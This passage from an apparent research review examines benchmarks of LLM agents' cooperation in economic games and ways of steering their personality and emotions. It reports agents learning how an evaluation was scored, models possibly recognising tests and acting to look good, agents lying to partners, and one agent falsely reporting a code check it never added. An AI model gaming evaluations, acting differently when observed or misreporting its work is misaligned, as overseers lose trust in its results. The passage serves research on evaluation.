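A more revealing check changes the payoffs so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so players should have rejected any offer below 40. The models responded to nine offers between 10 and 50 points, with twenty games for each.

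Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one trained to reason, switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it was using the human threshold from its training data. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40, so it failed to respond to the payoffs, but this doesn't look like memory of how people play. In a repeated dilemma, three of ten models defected in the last round even though the payoffs gave them no reason to, which looks more like memory of how such games usually end.

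New scenarios avoid some of this. Cobben and colleagues based theirs on risks that most game-theory textbooks don't cover. New scenarios may lose this advantage once they are published, because they can end up in the training data of later models. The organisers of the Concordia contest reduced this problem by withholding their final scenes.

### Whether models still pursue goals weakly

The shared-disaster game of Huynh and colleagues is a good test of this objection because four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. To find out why, the researchers first removed moral and dramatic words from the prompt, then also told the player that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows how many of 40 units each player contributed on average at zero risk.

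| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Words such as "disaster" were not the main reason for the contributions. Three of the four models that had been wasting money contributed far less once they had a goal, which suggests they had been following a default rule of paying a fair share.

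The models were not necessarily good at pursuing a stated goal. At a 10 percent risk, where a group does better by contributing nothing, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 units each. An extremely risk-averse player might do the same, but risk aversion probably doesn't explain most models' behaviour, because their contributions changed so little with the risk.

These were mostly cheaper models of the kind a company might run in large numbers. There is stronger evidence of goal pursuit elsewhere, including the earlier examples of near-constant defection in CoopEval's single-round games, GPT-5.2's last-round defections and the OpenAI agents' efforts to learn how an evaluation was scored. Tilli's objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, at least for capable models with a clear goal. But a test that supplies such a goal may mostly measure how well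 the model follows it, and be little help in predicting how the model would act under a vaguer instruction.

### Whether models recognise a test

Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test. It found such signs in 0.34 percent of the samples on average, and in no more than 2 percent for any model. This is encouraging, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Sonnet was looking for models that recognised a test and changed their behaviour to pass it, so it may have missed cases of recognition alone. The result also applies to realistic stories, and a ten-round game with a table of points is much easier to identify as an experiment.

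Recognising a test could raise or lower a model's cooperation score. A model that thinks it is taking a game-theory exam may defect because that is the textbook answer, while one that suspects a safety test may cooperate to look good. Bin Tareaf asked models afterwards, in separate sessions, whether they recognised the game, but this shows only that they could have recognised it while playing. A more direct method would be to place the same choice in an ordinary work task and in an obvious test, and compare what the model does.

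### Measuring properties separately

Tilli proposes two kinds of study of the separate properties that make cooperation more or less likely. One tests how a property affects what happens in a group, and the other measures how much of that property an agent has. Tilli lists 27 properties, drawn from a workshop at a 2025 retreat, in five clusters: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, handling of norms, and strategic behaviour. Tilli doesn't label them good or bad, because whether a property is good depends on the agent's other properties and on where the agent works.

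Exploitability can be measured with a partner that always defects, as described earlier. Three other properties on the list could be tested as follows.

A test of trustworthiness could have an ordering agent promise another firm's agent that it will buy no more than 100 parts this month. The supplier would then offer it a discount on 200, and the discount would grow with each repetition of the test. The result is the share of promises the agent keeps at each discount. A control group of agents that made no promise would show how many would have bought no more than 100 anyway.

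**Spite.** Offer an agent a choice between 6 points for itself and 6 for its partner, or 5 for itself and 1 for its partner. A selfish agent and a generous one would both choose the first option. An agent that chooses the second is giving up a point to make its partner worse off, or to finish ahead. (It may also have misread the payoffs, so the test needs a version with no partner.)

Researchers can test norm-following by placing an agent in a market where sellers always warn buyers of delays, although no written rule requires it. They can then check whether the agent also warns buyers, both when others can find out about a missing warning and when they can't. Tilli distinguishes agents that follow a norm to avoid consequences from those that follow it regardless.

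A focused test can use many different tasks for the same property, so the result doesn't depend on any single wording. It can also be easier to disguise. But each task is still a prompt, and a change of layout that moves cooperation by 76 points could presumably move promise-keeping too, so focused tests need the same checks on wording.

Measured properties are useful only if they predict what happens in groups. Huynh and colleagues provide an unusually clear example. When a group needed one more round of equal contributions to reach its target, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in the last round in 92 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers then took the 323 failed games in which Qwen3-235B had played alongside another model, and replaced its last-round zeros with payments of 2 units. By their calculation, 92 percent of those games would have succeeded.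 (They changed only the recorded numbers, and did not rerun the games.)

The example also illustrates the main objection to the proposal, that the list may omit a property that matters. No entry clearly covers a habit of skipping the last payment, and a tester who measured only altruism or trustworthiness might have missed it. Tilli acknowledges that a neglected or badly defined property could undermine earlier analysis, and suggests using simulated groups to check whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later version of the proposal, adds properties that appear only when an agent deals with others. Researchers would therefore still need group tests, but they would make a prediction before running them.

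### Tests on real work

Tests built from real tasks address the criticism that games are too simple. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on twelve open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working on its own copy and sending messages to its partner. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran tests for both features. The features were compatible, but the researchers' own separately written solutions conflicted in 77 percent of tasks, so the agents needed to coordinate.

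Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that had to add both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 30 percent with four. Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

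Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs closely. They attributed 42 percent to agents ignoring what their partner had told them, 32 percent to broken commitments and 26 percent to poor communication. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program.

The agent had nothing to gain by breaking its promise, since both agents needed the program to work. It may have lost track of its own edits rather than broken its word on purpose. CooperBench therefore mainly tests coordination and competence, and a low score is weak evidence about willingness to cooperate. A version in which one agent could make its feature faster by slowing down the other's would be closer to a social dilemma. The results also come from models of early 2026, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

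Realistic tests can also distort results. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026), which examines tests of agents that buy and sell, warns that a simulated economy partly creates the behaviour researchers attribute to the agent. For example, if a simulated supplier never stops dealing with an agent that cheats, the cheating will look like a trait of the agent even though it partly results from the lack of consequences.

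No published study seems to have compared models' scores in cooperation games with how they treat other agents in deployment. Affonso predicts that agents from different developers will be interchangeable in competitive settings such as auctions, but will produce different results in negotiations, joint ventures and shared resources. This is plausible but untested. Even laboratory tests agree poorly with each other. For the seven models compared earlier, the rank correlation between Affonso's scores and those of Cobben and colleagues is about 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With so few models the figure is very uncertain, but it gives no reason to expect either test to predict behaviour in a third setting well.

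Instructions from users may also outweigh any disposition that a game can measure. Affonso cites an experiment in which language-model agents complied with requests to be dishonest 79 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for people. A firm could make the missing comparison between test scores and real use by recording how often its agents keep agreements, give warnings and get cheated, then checking whether the benchmark ranked the models in the same order. It would need to give the models similar jobs and instructions, because differences in either could be mistaken for differences in willingness to cooperate.

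### What a benchmark report should state

Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" on which researchers state their claim, list the changes they tried and report which ones altered the result. For a cooperation benchmark, a sound report should include at least the following:

- **The full prompt.** This includes the goal, the names and order of the options, the payoffs and their units, the language, and what the agent knew about the number of rounds.
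- **The exact model version and settings.** Cooperation can change sharply between versions, so a score shouldn't carry over to a successor.
- **The partners.** Readers need to know how the partners behaved, what the agent knew about them, and how it responded to cooperation and defection.
- **The best achievable result.** Huynh and colleagues recommend reporting this along with any contributions that could no longer help, because a group can reach its target and still waste most of its money.
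- **A competence check.** Without one, a low score could reflect confusion.
- **Effects on outsiders.** A high score may come from collusion.
- **The range of scores across different versions of the test.** The versions should vary the wording, layout, option order and payoff size, and at least one should make the familiar answer wrong.
- **Evidence about test recognition.** The report should say how the researchers looked for it and what their method could have missed.
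- **The scope of the claim.** A result from one game supports a claim about that game, and a claim about deployment needs evidence from deployment.

No study can test every variation, and Ye and colleagues suggest starting with those most likely to affect the claim. Testing even a few can change how a reader interprets a score. A firm choosing an ordering agent would learn much more from reading that Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27 to 91 percent of decisions, depending on the size of the payoffs, than from a single percentage.

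## Setting an agent's personality

A firm that dislikes how its ordering agent cooperates can switch to another model or give the same model a different personality. A friendlier agent may avoid bidding wars with other firms' agents, but it may also keep ordering modestly while a rival builds a reserve every month.

### The Big Five

Most studies of agents' personalities use the Big Five, a set of broad traits that psychologists commonly use to describe people:

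- Openness is curiosity and interest in new ideas.
- Conscientiousness is being organised, responsible and persistent.
- Extraversion is sociability and energy in company.
- Agreeableness is kindness, trust and readiness to cooperate.
- Neuroticism is a tendency to worry and to react strongly to stress.

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that agreeable people tend to cooperate more and are easier to exploit. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 a standard 44-item personality questionnaire twenty times each. All three models scored between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5 for agreeableness and about 2 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.7 and 3.0. The models may simply have learned which answers sound good. A high agreeableness score also doesn't guarantee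 cooperation, since GPT-5 often defected in the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

### Three ways to give a model a personality

The easiest method is to describe the personality in the prompt, as a list of adjectives, a set of trait scores or a role such as "compassionate social worker". This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are secret.

Further training changes the model itself. A developer can train it on examples of the desired personality, on pairs of better and worse answers, or on rewards earned in games. The prompt then doesn't need to describe the personality, but each new personality requires another round of training.

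Steering changes the model's internal activations while it runs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, a long list of numbers, the activations, represents the token. Ong and colleagues steered a model towards or away from each of the Big Five traits. For agreeableness, the procedure was as follows:

1. They took a set of neutral, unfinished prompts and made two versions of each. One version began by telling the model that its personality was 100 percent agreeableness, and the other that it was 0 percent.
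2. They ran both versions through the model and subtracted one set of activations from the other at each layer.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the main direction along which these differences varied. This gave one direction per layer.
4. While the model played, they multiplied the direction by 3.5 and added it to the activations in a band of middle layers, for every token the model generated.

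The last step amounts to a simple sum:

new activations = old activations + (strength × direction)

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the prompts showed that agreeableness raised the first and didn't change the second. The direction would be (1, 0), and steering with a strength of 3.5 would change activations of (3, 2) to (6.5, 2). A negative strength makes the model less agreeable. Real layers have thousands of activations, and the direction usually changes most of them a little.

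*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods. In its tests with emotions, instructions worked most reliably but gave little control over intensity. Steering gave finer control, but too much of it damaged the text. Raising the steering strength from 0.55 to 0.80 in every layer of a small Llama model increased the share of open-ended answers that showed the intended emotion from 73 to 92 percent, but reduced fluency from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5. Anyone who steers an agent therefore needs to check that it can still do its job.

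### What happened when a model became more agreeable

Ong and colleagues used Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. The payoffs were years in prison. If both players cooperated, each served 1 year, and if both defected, each served 3. If only one defected, that player went free and the other served 5.

The model first played scripted partners that always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. In a further test, the players announced their moves before each round, and the researchers measured how often the model's move differed from the one it had announced. One scripted partner in this test followed the model's announcement, and a selfish one defected whatever the model announced. The table gives median rates.

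| Measure | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Forgiveness | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Retaliation | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Lying to the partner that followed announcements | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Lying to the selfish partner | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Steering towards agreeableness, conscientiousness or openness also reduced median unprovoked defection to zero. Conscientiousness reduced lying almost as much as agreeableness did, to 0.10 and 0.20 with the two partners.

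An exploitability of 0.44 means that the agreeable model cooperated with a constant defector in about four rounds out of ten. Each time it cooperated, it served 5 years instead of 3. Over a whole game, cooperating added about 9 years to the 30 it would have served by always defecting, and took about 13 years off its partner's sentence.

The forgiveness and retaliation figures come only from games with random partners. A random partner's moves don't depend on how the model treats it, so forgiving it can't restore cooperation. The model became more lenient in these games, but the results can't show whether leniency would have helped it with a partner that had defected by mistake.

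Finally, two steered copies of the model played each other. When both were agreeable, they served 60 percent fewer years in total than two unsteered copies. Under the game's payoffs, a pair's total for ten rounds must be between 20 and 60 years, so a 60 percent reduction is possible only if the unsteered pair served at least 50 years and the agreeable pair served no more than 24. This means the agreeable copies must have cooperated in nearly every round and the unsteered copies almost never.

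The researchers also report that agreeable and conscientious agents did worst for themselves. But the personal score was the difference between the two players' years in prison, so it shows how far an agent fell behind its partner. Two agreeable agents could tie on this score and still spend far less time in prison than two defectors. The poor personal scores must come from games between an agreeable agent and a less agreeable one.

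The study tested one small model on one payoff table, and the prompt named the game and its two options. The researchers also chose the steering strength to make the effect as large as possible, so they did not look for a milder setting that might keep most of the cooperation while leaving the model less exploitable. Some of the model's reasoning was also poor. In one sample, the conscientious version recommended always cooperating as the most beneficial strategy "even if Prisoner B consistently defects", which would mean 50 years in prison instead of 30.

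### Personalities given by instructions

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2023) wrote fifteen role descriptions for GPT-3.5, three for each of five groups. One altruistic role was "a selfless philanthropist", and one competitive role was "a ruthless equities trader". They also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters and the order of the options, to create 450 simulated participants. Each played six-round prisoner's dilemmas with four scripted partners.

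| Group | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Control (no particular attitude) | 56% |
| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

The groups ranked as expected by how often they cooperated, but the differences were modest. The competitors, including the ruthless trader, still cooperated a third of the time, and results within each group varied widely. The prompt also told every participant to earn as much money as possible, which may have made the altruists defect more often.

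Newer models follow such descriptions much more closely. Sakai and colleagues wrote each model's own questionnaire scores into its prompt, then changed one trait's score at a time to 1 or 5. The models played ten-round games against five fixed strategies. When agreeableness was 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated. The other four traits had little effect on either model.

With agreeableness at 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with constant defectors and random players, and earned less than with any other personality. GPT-5 was more selective. Even with its own personality scores, which were already high in agreeableness, it cooperated almost every time with partners that always cooperated or reciprocated, and no longer defected in the last round. Its cooperation with constant defectors hardly changed.

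Some of this effect may come from the wording. The prompt expressed an agreeableness score of 4.27 as "generally cooperative and trusting", and the game's options were "Cooperate" and "Defect", so a model could match the words without considering the payoffs.

Hostile wording can also exaggerate the effect of a trait. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) had agents bargain over the price of consumer products. Their standard description of low agreeableness used words such as "unkind", "selfish" and "harsh". A milder version described the agent as direct, candid and sceptical of consensus. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal.

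| Model | No personality | High agreeableness | Low, hostile wording | Low, milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |

More deals are not necessarily better for both firms. An agreeable purchasing agent might close twice as many deals by paying too much. The seller lost every dollar the buyer saved, and the agreement rates don't show which of them gave way on price.

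In some models, the personality hardly matters. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) gave four small open models 20 short life stories. The characters included a trusting student, a cynic and an unemployed man in debt. In each of 160 sessions, an agent talked with a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini and played fifteen rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with it, where "split" meant cooperating and "steal" meant defecting. Both players split in about 74 percent of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most sessions, even though a quarter of the characters were self-interested. The two Gemma models varied more.

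The "analytical" characters exploited their partner most, slightly more than the openly self-interested ones. But only two of the twenty characters were analytical, with 16 sessions between them, and one of the two was a gambler. The partner also had no fixed strategy, so its choices may have shaped the results.

### Steering with interpretable features

Besides contrasting prompts, steering directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the words that activate it most, and can then add its direction to the activations like any other steering direction.

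In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) searched for features that change how small models play the prisoner's dilemma. Chojnacki put each of the 64 possible three-round histories in the prompt and measured the model's probability of defecting in the fourth round.

| Feature | Model | Defection, feature subtracted | Defection, unsteered | Defection, feature added |
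|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Gemma 2B | 69% | About 55% | 22% |
| Good faith or bad faith | Llama 3 8B | 75% | About 70% | 47% |
| Trust | Gemma 2B | 50% | About 55% | 47% |

Adding the good-faith feature lowers defection by about 23 percentage points compared with the unsteered model. The 28-point reduction that Chojnacki reports is the difference between adding the feature and subtracting it.

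The trust feature's weak effect shows the risk of choosing features by name. The feature was not active when the model read the prompt, even though trust seems central to this game. The sacrifice feature had a large effect, but it was found by searching more than two thousand features, so some of that effect may be specific to this prompt. These figures are also averages over all 64 histories, so they don't show whether the steered model cooperated more with partners that had cooperated or with partners that had cheated it.

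### Whether a cooperative agent has to be easy to exploit

Agreeableness made Mistral-Nemo easier to exploit, but a partner would still have served less time by always cooperating than by always defecting. A constant cooperator would have served about 1 year a round, because the agreeable model hardly ever defected unprovoked. A constant defector would have gone free in the 44 percent of rounds when the model cooperated and served 3 years in the others, or about 1.7 years a round on average. With these payoffs, constant defection is better for the partner than constant cooperation only if the agent cooperates with a defector more than two thirds of the time.

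The agreeable model still lost a lot by continuing to offer cooperation. Some agents cooperate readily but are much harder to exploit. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6, with no assigned personality, nearly always returned cooperation but rarely cooperated after a defection. GPT-5 with an agreeable profile behaved in a broadly similar way. Agreeableness therefore makes some models easier to exploit, but a capable model can largely avoid this trade-off.

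Describing a conditional strategy instead of a trait might be one way to produce such behaviour deliberately. The trait "agreeable" encourages an agent to cooperate but leaves it to decide when to stop, whereas a conditional rule specifies this. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) includes a conditional persona, although a hostile one, with the instruction "If the opponent has cooperated before, exploit that trust by choosing D", where D means defect.

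The same format could describe a good partner. A firm could tell its ordering agent to play tit-for-tat but overlook the first reserve in case it was a mistake. With the usual payoffs, a partner that exploited this would gain 2 points once, and the agent would lose 3.

None of the studies above compared a trait with a conditional rule in the same model, so it is only a reasonable guess that the rule works better. A tester could run one model with no personality, with high agreeableness, and with the rule. The rule works if the agent stops cooperating with a constant defector but keeps cooperating with a partner that defects only once.

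Agents may not reliably follow an instruction to reciprocate, because it would have to overcome their existing tendencies. Han and colleagues distinguished reciprocity, or how much a partner's last move affects an agent's next one, from persistence, or how much the agent's own last move does. Persistence was stronger in their games. Four of the five models still reciprocated to some extent, but Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated.

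A rule also covers only the moves its author thought of. The ordering rule doesn't cover warning another firm of a shortage, but an agreeable agent might do so unprompted. A firm could combine a considerate trait with a strict rule for decisions where cheating is costly.

Training can also set an agent's personality. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns from its own rewards, made several open models greedy in social dilemmas, even though they had started out inclined to cooperate. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that tended to cooperate too much.

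The researchers got better results by adapting a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better things turn out after it than they do on average. Ordinary training strengthens actions that have a positive advantage for the agent itself. The new method strengthens an action according to a different sum:

own advantage now + *β* × (partner's advantage now) × (own advantages so far)

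The last factor gives more weight to recent rounds, and *β* sets how much the extra term counts. When the agent has been doing well, this factor is positive and training favours actions that help the partner. It turns negative if the partner has been cheating the agent, and training then favours actions that hurt the partner. The agent therefore learns to reciprocate without being given an explicit rule.

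Across three two-player dilemmas, including one with free conversation, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned more together than agents with ordinary training and resisted exploitation by greedy ones. In a harder test, a greedy agent kept learning while its Advantage Alignment partner stayed fixed, but it did not learn to exploit that partner. The method requires the partner's rewards during training but not afterward. These rewards are available in a simulation but not from a competitor's real agent.

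An agreeable agent is also at less risk if it can choose its partners. *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026) simulated populations in which agents could form and drop connections. In highly agreeable populations, agreeable agents gradually connected with each other and avoided the rest. Any personal benefit took time to appear, though. With one setting of the simulation, it took about 45 turns in highly agreeable populations and about 10 in less agreeable ones. A ten-round game with a fixed partner would not show this benefit.

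### Whether a personality lasts

The longest games in these tests of assigned personalities lasted fifteen rounds. An agent that places monthly orders would pass that point in its second year, and one that negotiates every hour would pass it on its first day. The studies also mostly report averages over whole games, which could hide a personality that fades towards the end.

A personality description at the start of a prompt may have less and less effect as the history after it grows. Steering acts on every new token, so a longer history doesn't dilute it in the same way, although a long record of betrayal could still outweigh it. The results here don't show whether either method's effect lasts longer.

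There is more evidence about pressure from a partner. In Phelps and Russell's games, altruistic personas in the two earlier versions of GPT-3.5 cooperated less with uncooperative partners. In the latest version, they cooperated at least 75 percent of the time with every kind of partner, including those that always defected. Ong and colleagues' steered model also stayed mostly honest when its partner was selfish, with a median lying rate of 0.10.

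Whether an agent is acting out of character depends on the personality it was given. An agent that stops cooperating with a partner who cheats is out of character if it was told to be a selfless philanthropist, but not if it was told to be a fair-minded negotiator. Testers should therefore write down beforehand how each personality ought to treat a partner who cheats.

A good test of persistence could have an agent play a hundred rounds with a partner that cooperates, defects for ten rounds in the middle, and then cooperates again. If the agent reciprocates less at the end than at the start, the tester can begin a new conversation that contains only the last few rounds. If reciprocation recovers, the long history was probably weakening the personality's effect. The tester could also let the partner send messages urging the agent to drop its role, since a real competitor would have a reason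 to do this.

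## Setting an agent's emotional state

A personality should last, but an emotional state can change from one order to the next. A firm might want its ordering agent to stay calm during a shortage, while a rival might want to make it anxious. Studies use the word "emotion" for three different things:

- a state that the prompt assigns, for example by telling the agent that it is angry;
- a direction that researchers add to the model's activations by steering;
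- a feeling that the partner displays, for example in a picture of its face.

The prompt and the steering change the agent itself, while the display gives it information, possibly false, about its partner. None of these methods shows that the model feels anything. A model told that it is angry may defect because angry people in its training texts behave that way.

### Emotions assigned in the prompt

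Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, in *EAI* (2024), built what they describe as the first framework for testing how emotions affect models' decisions in games and ethical dilemmas. Their prompts assigned each model anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear, and either gave no cause, named the co-player as the cause, or named something unrelated.

An earlier paper by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (2024), gives the wording of the prompts. To make a model angry, the prompt told it that the co-player or another colleague had plagiarised the model's ideas. To make it happy, the prompt told it that the co-player had just finished a project that mattered to the model, or that the model had been for a walk in a sunny park. The prompts also said that the emotion "can affect your choices", which comes close to asking the model to show an effect.

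In *EAI*, the models played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and the concert problem (where two friends prefer different concerts but want to go together) against five scripted partners. They also played a public goods game and two bargaining games. Anger and fear led to more defection in the prisoner's dilemma, especially in larger models. In the public goods game, commercial models tended to contribute little, and anger and disgust strengthened this tendency. GPT-4 earned more than the other models, and emotions changed its earnings less than theirs.

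The earlier paper, which tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found that anger increased defection in almost every version of the prisoner's dilemma, especially when the partner had caused it. Fear and sadness usually did the same. The exception was a partner that switched between cooperating and defecting every round. GPT-4 always defected against this partner when given no emotion, but cooperated several times when given fear. The partner's moves didn't depend on GPT-4's, so each time GPT-4 cooperated, it earned a dollar less than it would have by defecting and gained nothing later.

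The evidence on whether happiness makes agents more cooperative is mixed. According to the abstract of *EAI*, cooperation sometimes dropped even under positive emotions, but according to its section on the prisoner's dilemma, happiness consistently raised cooperation. The paper gives no cooperation percentages that would settle the matter.

Other games provide clearer cases. Happiness lowered the share that four of eleven models gave away in the dictator game (Claude 3 Haiku, Mixtral, OpenChat and the smaller Llama 2), though it raised the share for six others. In the earlier paper, happiness also made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 insist more often on their own favourite in the concert problem. Both effects are hard to reconcile with the idea that a happy agent is a safe one, although neither giving less nor insisting on a favourite concert is defection in a social dilemma.

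The two bargaining games, the dictator game and the ultimatum game, are better documented. In the ultimatum game, a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing. The table gives GPT-3.5's averages over five repetitions of the experiment.

| Emotion in the prompt | Share given, dictator game | Share offered, ultimatum game | Offers accepted, ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 33% | 32% |
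| Anger | 22% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Disgust | 27% | 28% | 5% |
| Fear | 32% | 37% | 24% |
| Happiness | 40% | 37% | 62% |
| Sadness | 34% | 37% | 15% |

Anger made the model offer less as a proposer. As a responder, according to the earlier paper, it rejected even offers of almost the whole sum. Asking it to reason step by step first made it accept more of the favourable offers, but its acceptance rate was still far too low.

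Some of these effects may come from confusion rather than emotion. In one printed game of the concert problem, GPT-3.5, set to be angry, wrote that its choice would earn it at least 7 dollars whatever its partner did. It would actually earn 7 dollars only if its partner chose the same concert, and nothing otherwise.

### Emotional alignment

Mozikov and colleagues call a model emotionally aligned when an emotion changes its decisions in the same direction as it changes people's. For instance, their review of experiments found that sad people offer more in the ultimatum game, so a model that also offers more when sad is aligned on that point. Emotional alignment doesn't measure whether an agent serves its user or cooperates, so a model that became as spiteful as an angry person would score well.

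By this measure, GPT-3.5 resembled people more than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 usually proposed an even split, and few emotions changed that. But in Russian, GPT-3.5 matched people poorly, while GigaChat, a model trained mainly on Russian, matched them much better.

The measure records only the direction of a change, so it counts GPT-3.5's refusal of nearly every offer as a humanlike reaction to anger. How people react is also disputed. Both papers cite a study by Proto, Sgroi and Nazneen, but the earlier paper cites it as evidence that happiness lowers people's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, while *EAI* cites it as evidence that happiness raises cooperation.

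The direction of an emotion's effect on a model can even change between repetitions of the same experiment. In its main results, *EAI* reports that GPT-3.5, like people, gives more in the dictator game when afraid. The figures behind that result match the first of five repetitions, in which fear raised the share given from 33 to 37 percent. In each of the other four, fear lowered the share, on average from about 38 to 31 percent. The same reversal happened with sadness. GPT-3.5 matched people on only three of the five emotions in that game, and two of those matches, fear and sadness, depend on which repetition is used.

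All these models are old, and it is hard to say how newer ones would respond to the same prompts. Newer models follow personality descriptions more closely than GPT-3.5 did, so they may also follow an instruction to be angry more closely. But GPT-4 was steadier than GPT-3.5, and its successors may be steadier still. A firm that plans to give a current model an emotional setting would have to test its effect.

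### Steering small models towards an emotion

A prompt that names an emotion may only make the model role-play that emotion. Steering instead changes the model's activations directly, without naming the emotion. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of real events that had made people angry, joyful, afraid, disgusted, sad or surprised. They extracted a direction for each emotion from the activations these texts produced, and added it to the middle third of a model's layers while the model made decisions.

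They tested 23 small models, none larger than about 4 billion parameters, on seven kinds of game. The scenarios came from the board game Diplomacy, the computer game StarCraft II and invented situations at work. Two measures summarise the results:

drift = average of |choice with emotion − neutral choice| ÷ range of possible choices

aligned drift = average of *d* × (choice with emotion − neutral choice) ÷ range of possible choices

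Here *d* is 1 if research on people predicts an increase, −1 if it predicts a decrease and 0 if it predicts neither. In a game with two options, drift is the share of decisions that changed. The table gives averages over the games for models that answered without reasoning first. The paper also reports a control in which the researchers steered with a random direction, which appears to be the last column of its main table.

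| Model | Drift, emotions | Drift, random direction | Aligned drift, emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.3% | 36.9% | 3.9% |
| Zamba2 2.7B | 28.9% | 29.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22.8% | 23.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 23.8% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 15.8% | 16.2% | 1.8% |

The random directions changed decisions about as much as the emotions did, so most of the drift probably comes from disturbing the model at all, not from the emotion. The emotions did have some effect of their own, because aligned drift, the net movement in the human direction, was never more than 0.8 percent either way under random directions. Under the emotions, it was largest for the best-documented human reactions, such as rejecting offers in the ultimatum game, where it exceeded 30 percent for some models. In the prisoner's dilemma it never exceeded 11 percent. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 4B changed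 39 percent of its decisions in that game, but its aligned drift was about 1 percent.

The steering also probably did not always produce the intended emotion. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and tested whether the intended emotion became the model's most likely answer when asked how it felt. At a strength of 1, within the range used in the games, this happened in 20 of 88 layers for anger, 3 for happiness and none for the other four. Steering many layers together, as in the games, may work better, but the check doesn't establish that.

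Reasoning made 18 of the 23 models drift more. Lin and colleagues suggest that an emotional bias builds up over a long chain of reasoning. This is plausible, but reasoning also increased the drift caused by random directions. For Qwen3 4B, drift rose from 15.8 to 23.9 percent with emotions and from 16.2 to 24.5 percent with random directions. A simpler explanation is that a longer text gives any disturbance more chances to change the answer.

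The researchers also tried a simple program that read the model's reasoning, flagged decisions that emotion had probably changed, and prompted the model to reconsider them. This lowered drift in all five models tested, but only by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Positive, excited or in control

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces named emotions with three scales from psychology. Valence runs from negative to positive, arousal from calm to excited, and dominance from helpless to in control. Anger and fear, for example, are both negative and high in arousal, but an angry person usually feels more in control than a frightened one.

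The method, called E-STEER, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features of the model's activations that change with each scale. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B pairs of prompts that set the same task but assigned different emotions. They kept the features with the largest and most consistent differences within pairs, then steered the model along them at one layer, with settings from −10 to 10. They can set all three scales at once, though they acknowledge the scales are not fully independent.

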